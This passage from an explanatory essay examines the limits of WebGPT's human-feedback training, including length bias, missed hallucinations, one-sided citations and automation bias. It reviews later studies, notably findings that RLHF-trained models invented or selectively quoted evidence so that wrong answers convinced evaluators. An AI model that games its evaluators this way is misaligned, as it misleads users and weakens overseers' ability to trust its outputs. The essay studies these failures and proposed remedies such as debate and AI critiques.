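This is strong evidence that a reward model can turn a slight preference for length into a large one, but WebGPT may not have had the problem as much. Singhal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model without a browser, and the best WebGPT model used best-of-64 instead of reinforcement learning. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time. But WebGPT's best-of-64 answers clearly beat its ordinary ones, so its reward model probably rewarded more than length.

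The comparisons also contain other information that a model can learn. Singhal and colleagues added training pairs that each contained an answer to the right question and an answer to a different one. This halved the correlation with length, to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%.

Xu and colleagues found from the contractors' explanations that conciseness and specificity decided their choices far more often than the experts'. People who say they like concise answers may still usually choose the longer one, because specific details take up space. The instructions may also have encouraged this by ranking additional helpful information above avoiding irrelevant information. Part of the preference for length could therefore be a preference for supported detail, which the team wanted. The contractors' claim-by-claim annotations could help separate the two, but OpenAI released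 only the overall score.

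## What could human evaluators not check?

WebGPT's contractors could check whether a quoted passage supported a sentence, but Nakano and colleagues wrote that this check could miss small, plausible fabrications and genuine quotations that give a one-sided picture. They also noted that people disagree about which sources to trust, and that citations can make a wrong answer look authoritative.

### Subtle hallucinations

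The team believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because contractors found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Its indirect evidence was that earlier research had found models hallucinate less in conversation when they can look things up, and that WebGPT's answers to ELI5 questions were about as accurate as the demonstrators'. The accuracy comparison is weak evidence, because it compares WebGPT with people rather than with GPT-3 and depends on the same contractors who had trouble spotting hallucinations. The errors the team did find were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, which are easy to miss because most of the sentence matches the source.

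Nakano and colleagues distinguished such failures from "imitative falsehoods", which the training objective rewards. GPT-3 learned to predict text from the internet. If people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a perfect predictor will write it too, and more data or computing power will not help. Non-imitative falsehoods, which include most hallucinations, are failures to meet the objective, such as an invented date, so better training should make them rarer.

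By this definition, training on human judgments can create new imitative falsehoods, because the reward model learns to give high scores to any kind of false claim that contractors regularly accept.

### Common misconceptions

The team tested for imitative falsehoods with TruthfulQA, a set of short questions written to draw out common misconceptions. Human judges rated 75% of the best model's answers as true, and 54% as both true and informative. The remaining 21% that were true told the reader little, like "I have no comment". WebGPT models of every size beat every GPT-3 model on both measures but did worse than people.

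The 54% is the more useful figure, because a model can score well on truth by declining to answer. With one of the two prompts the team tried, the largest GPT-3 model answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. The 75% may also be slightly too high, because about 3% of WebGPT's answers were accidentally left empty and counted as true. This happened when the team cut the answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence.

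Nakano and colleagues credited the improvement to reliable sources, which Bing's filtering and the contractors' instructions both favored. But WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it began by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The team suspected that such questions differed too much from the ELI5 questions WebGPT had trained on.

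### One-sided evidence

Training rewarded references that contractors found convincing, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly. If one study finds that a supplement works and five find that it does not, an answer that quotes only the first could pass every support check, because the contractor sees only the passages the model chose. For this reason, OpenAI expected that citations would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy."

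Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI already saw signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They ran a small experiment using ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For each, they wrote a skeptical question, a neutral one and one that took the belief for granted. For the moon landing, they asked whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. WebGPT models of all three sizes answered the 60 questions. The researchers counted an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims.

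Questions that assumed the false belief tended to produce more inaccurate answers. All three models still refuted the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. The wording of the question had no clear effect on the tendency. The team considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. The questions also differed in difficulty, since it is easier to give the date of the moon landing than to respond to a false premise about it.

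These results do not fit well with the team's broader statement that WebGPT usually accepts a question's assumptions. Accepting a false premise is also different from choosing sources because people will find them convincing. The team had a good argument that its training rewarded selective references, but little evidence that WebGPT had learned to choose sources this way.

A contractor who only checked each sentence against its source would also not have learned which cultures an answer left out. The 64 answers about weddings named America far more often than any other culture. Eight answers stated that there is no standard wedding, but seven of these still included typically Western details. The answer with the highest reward model score stated only that there is no standard *American* wedding. When asked about a Vietnamese wedding, the model usually described one, so it could find that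 information.

### Trust in sources and in citations

Nakano and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree with their judgment calls about which sources contractors should trust. Other researchers had proposed general standards for truthful AI, but contractors needed much more specific rules. The team called for researchers from different disciplines to develop criteria that are practical and give good grounds for believing a claim.

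The team's worry about authority was more about users than contractors. People tend to rely too much on automated systems, which is known as automation bias, and citations may make this worse. The team cared about trust as well as accuracy because a more accurate system could leave people with more false beliefs if they trusted it more. As an invented example, suppose 40% of one system's answers are false and readers believe half of its answers, whether true or false. They will believe a false answer 20% of the time. If a second system is wrong only 25% of the time but readers believe 90% of its answers, they will believe a false answer 22.5% of the time.

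### The proposed remedies

The team's main proposal for countering selective evidence was debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the supplement example, an opposing model could point out the five studies that the answer left out. To reduce the use of unreliable sources, the team suggested training on questions chosen to make the model fail, but warned that this would require close attention to how contractors judged sources.

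Hilton had seen early signs of trouble with WebGPT, but he still expected training on human judgments to go "pretty far" in the short term. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he proposed AI-written critiques and debate. He also set a tentative target that, in ordinary use, 99.9% of a future assistant's unhedged claims would avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. He thought future models could reach this target with WebGPT's methods, some form of debate and adversarial training.

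Schulman later described a similar problem with ChatGPT. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, he said it was "getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models". Long answers often mix correct and incorrect claims, and labelers may lack the information to verify them. Schulman said human approval rewards what is convincing and sounds right, and suggested using other AI models to help with training.

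### Do people prefer well-supported answers?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined the team's concern about citations in four early commercial search engines that wrote answers with citations, using 1,450 queries for each. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

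| Search engine | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Usefulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

People rated YouChat the most useful, although its citations were the least accurate and supported few of its sentences. Across the four engines, usefulness tended to fall as citation accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.96. But this is based on only four averages, and the usefulness ratings were all close together. Liu and colleagues suggested that engines which copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but sometimes failed to answer the question. For example, Bing Chat answered a question about the evolution of society with accurately cited statements about biological evolution. So people may have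 had good reason to find some well-cited answers less useful.

The same people rated usefulness and checked the citations, so they could find missing support when the task required it. But WebGPT's contractors could usually skip the claim-by-claim checks, and training used only their overall rating.

A larger study, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), collected about 12,650 votes from ordinary users who compared pairs of answers from AI systems with web search. In about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline checked whether each citation supported its claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The researchers then estimated how each type of citation was related to votes, using the same kind of statistical model as WebGPT's preference formula.

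Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. For either type, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalized scale would win about 57% of the time, all else being equal. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. These results fit the team's warning that citations can create undeserved trust, but they don't confirm it, because the study did not add or remove citations to see whether votes changed. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations. The votes recorded only which answer people preferred, so they don't establish whether people believed it.

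### How well can people check support?

Checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than checking whether the claim is true, but people make mistakes at it too. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how trained human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences in AI-written answers. When the judges couldn't see GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with it 56% of the time. Given how often the judges and GPT-4o used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement.

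Another person then rechecked 537 of the disagreements from this test and a second one in which judges saw GPT-4o's labels. In the first test, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. Some human judges had the evidence on the screen but overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, while others seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence. The recheck covered only disagreements, so it does not show that GPT-4o was more accurate overall.

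Researchers can measure such mistakes by planting errors for people to find. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four out of five of these contained an error the researchers had planted. The study concluded that expert checking was unreliable. A similar test with WebGPT's contractors could have shown how many subtle hallucinations they missed.

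Newer research agents, which may search the web dozens of times before writing a report, still often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of citations led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 reduced this figure from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

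AI judges produced these scores, and the method may understate some models' performance. The judges failed any claim they were uncertain about, and the software sometimes applied one citation to several preceding sentences. Other tests have given very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The scores therefore depend heavily on the questions and the grading, and do not show whether citations have improved since 2023.

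This research confirms that an answer can link to a working, relevant page that does not support its claim. OpenAI had worried about a more complex failure, in which an answer's sources support each claim but leave out important evidence. Such an answer could score 100% on these tests.

### Do models learn to mislead evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing that prediction (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage, but only three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test.

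Training made people approve more of the models' answers but barely improved correctness. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
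| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models sometimes invented evidence or quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. WebGPT's software prevented invented quotations but still allowed selective ones.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they described in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not identify the correct answer. The model being trained received only a shortened passage, which lacked the necessary information in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to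 sound correct.

The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, this time restoring the passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings.

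Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. The team argued that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The critics have the better case about ordinary training, because the original paper presented its setup as standard without mentioning these restrictions.

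However, WebGPT shared part of the problem, because its reward model received the quotes but not the pages they came from, so it could not assess whether they had been chosen fairly. But unlike the model in Wen's reading task, WebGPT could search for the information it needed. Wen's experiment therefore confirms only that training against a judge that cannot check the facts can make wrong answers more convincing to people. This is consistent with the WebGPT team's prediction about selective references, but does not show that a system like WebGPT would learn to mislead.

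### Has AI help for evaluators worked?

OpenAI researchers tried one of Hilton's proposed remedies in *Self-critiquing models* (2022). They trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and the critiques helped people find problems they would otherwise have missed. Wen and colleagues noted that the researchers tested this method on subtle, misleading errors, which most work on AI help had not done.

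Later results are more mixed. When Thakur and colleagues showed human judges GPT-4o's labels, the judges' agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72%. The labels may have helped the judges notice evidence, or the judges may have simply accepted them. The two groups of judgments also covered different topics, which may explain part of the increase.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this kind of overreliance more directly by giving people different forms of AI help with fact-checking. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help, even if they also saw how confident it was. Debate avoided this problem but didn't help when the AI was right, and people may have ignored it. This is discouraging for debate, the WebGPT team's preferred remedy, though the study tested it as an aid to fact-checkers and not as a way to train models.
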